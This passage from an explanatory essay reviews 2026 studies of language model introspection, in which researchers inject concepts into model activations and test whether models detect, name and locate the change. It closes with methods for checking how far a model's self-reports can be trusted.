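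At other layers, it reported injections into itself more often, but it still accepted some absurd suggestions. At one layer and strength, it said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3 per cent of its coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rate for injections into itself was higher than for any of these questions, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect at those layers, though it might explain a good part of it.

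### Naming the thought, and saying where it came from

Gemma 3 27B seems to do better at naming injected concepts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept images as well as text, asking each what it saw, whether it had an injected thought, and what the thought was about. When Gemma was given a plain grey image, it named the injected concept as a thought, without also claiming to see it, in 35 per cent of trials. It reported an injection in only three of 972 trials without one.

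They also gave Gemma the same injections but asked for the first word that came to mind. It gave the concept's exact name only 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.3 per cent when they asked about injected thoughts. So Gemma doesn't seem to have succeeded only because the injection made the word more likely. This counts against a purely content-free account, at least for Gemma. None of the other models did clearly better when asked about injected thoughts, although one couldn't follow the instructions for the comparison.

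Gemma was much worse at identifying where a concept had come from. It sometimes reported the injected concept as something visible, and did so in about half of the trials when the injection was twice as strong. When the picture showed a real object, correct reports of a different, injected concept fell from 35 to 3 per cent. With a slightly different prompt, Gemma reported injected thoughts for 93 per cent of pictures of objects even though the researchers had injected nothing. It reported "temptation" for a picture of an apple and "loyalty" for a picture of a dog.

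Gemma seems to respond to something real without being able to tell whether it comes from an injection, a picture or an association with the picture. People can similarly mistake the ease of reading a word for familiarity.

### An alarm or a monitor?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the usual test can't distinguish detecting an injection from detecting that something is odd. In a test with only normal and injected trials, "someone changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but began the prompt with text such as "You are obsessed with X".

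Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B could distinguish injected trials from normal ones, but they often classified the new trials as injections too. The researchers then added a separate answer option for manipulation through the text. Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

Singh and colleagues found a simpler problem with another experiment, in which Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a pattern in a model's activations. After seeing some labeled examples, the model could label new sentences, which seemed to show that it could read the pattern. But a simple classifier that used only the words of each sentence did at least as well, so the model hadn't needed any private information. When Singh and colleagues used an arbitrary pattern unrelated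 to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common label.

Concept injection avoids that problem because the text is the same with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues think that introspection in the strong sense requires more than private information. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size could be accurate. Its report would depend on the activations, and it would do better than an outsider who saw only the text. It would still be only an alarm, though, and Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model forms a separate representation of its own state and uses it to produce the report.

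One reply is that noticing something unusual in oneself is a kind of self-knowledge. Someone who wakes up feeling ill may be right that something is wrong even if she can't tell whether the cause is an infection or a drug's side effect. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might detect something without identifying its source. Their experiment therefore counts against the claim that models recognise injections as injections, but leaves open whether they have a cruder sense of their own states.

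Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) define introspection more generously in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They count detecting an internal change as introspective if the report depends on the change through an internal route and doesn't just translate it directly into an answer. They gave three small models a prompt with ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one token or at none, and asked which token they had changed. They scored only the first token of each answer. On average, the models identified the changed token 44 to 66 per cent of the time.

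The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In each model, they found 32 "gate" heads that influenced whether it reported a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that helped determine which token it named. When they restored the gate heads' normal outputs, the models often answered "none" even if the router heads still carried the location.

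In another test, the researchers gave the gate heads the outputs from an injection at one token and the router heads the outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' token in about 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' token in 3 to 5 per cent. Reporting a change and locating it therefore depend on partly separate mechanisms. Whether the models reported a change also depended more on how well the gate heads detected it than on its size.

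This takes more than checking the size of the activations, and random patterns of the same size didn't lead to correct answers. But an elaborate alarm could also have one part that decides whether to ring and another that lights up the right room on a panel. Zou and colleagues also used only the concepts that had worked best in an earlier test, so their success rates don't apply to concepts in general.

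Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give a reason for caution when a model correctly reports where a pattern was injected. They injected a strong pattern into one of nine sentences as OLMo 3 32B read them, then trained a simple classifier to identify that sentence from the activations at the point where the model had to answer.

| Stage of training | Classifier correct (%) | Model correct (%) |
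|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |

Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. Early in training, therefore, the activations clearly contained the location, but it had no useful effect on the answer. Even before training, when the network's connections were still random, the classifier was right 37 per cent of the time. The network's design carries traces of an injection forward without a monitor, so training may only have to connect an easily available trace to the answer.

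Reporting the location is still an achievement, since the young model couldn't do it. But Rubin and colleagues point out that a model that can do this needn't have broader access to its own computation. They also cite Tang and colleagues, who found that an accurate report may rely on a signal that merely accompanies the one it describes. Training on cases in which researchers had directly changed the signal reduced this problem.

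### Which self-reports can people rely on?

Some trust is most justified when a model reports how much named factors mattered in a choice, especially if it has been trained on reports that researchers could check. Even then, a correlation of .75 between the reported and actual weights leaves about 44 per cent of the variation in the weights unexplained.

A user can test such a report without looking inside the model. Suppose the model recommends one of two flats and reports that noise mattered most. She can swap the noise levels, leave everything else alone, and ask again in a new conversation. If noise mattered most, the recommendation should usually change over a series of such pairs. She can also ask another model to guess which factor most affected the first one's recommendation. If it guesses equally well, the first model's report may still be true, but she could have learned the same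 thing without it.

A report that something has changed a model's activations may be worth investigating if the model seldom makes such reports without a reason. A denial is worth much less. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and a model reports 20 per cent of the injections and never raises a false alarm. When it says that it notices nothing, the chance of an injection is still

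(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 per cent.

Before relying on either answer, researchers should also test odd prompts without an injection and ask injected models unrelated questions, such as ones about hands and cows. They should separately check whether the model names the injected thought correctly, since it may detect a change and then guess "apple".

There is little reason to trust a model's account of a calculation it didn't write out. The account can suggest what to look for, but to test it, researchers would have to change the supposed steps inside the model and see whether the answer changed. When the model has written out its steps, a user can alter one and ask it to continue. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step.

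Newer models may do better, since the most capable ones that Lindsey tested generally performed best. But success with one kind of report is weak evidence of success with another. In *Self-Interpretability*, training on some choices improved reports about others, but Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether it helped models describe a different kind of process, such as how they add 36 and 59.
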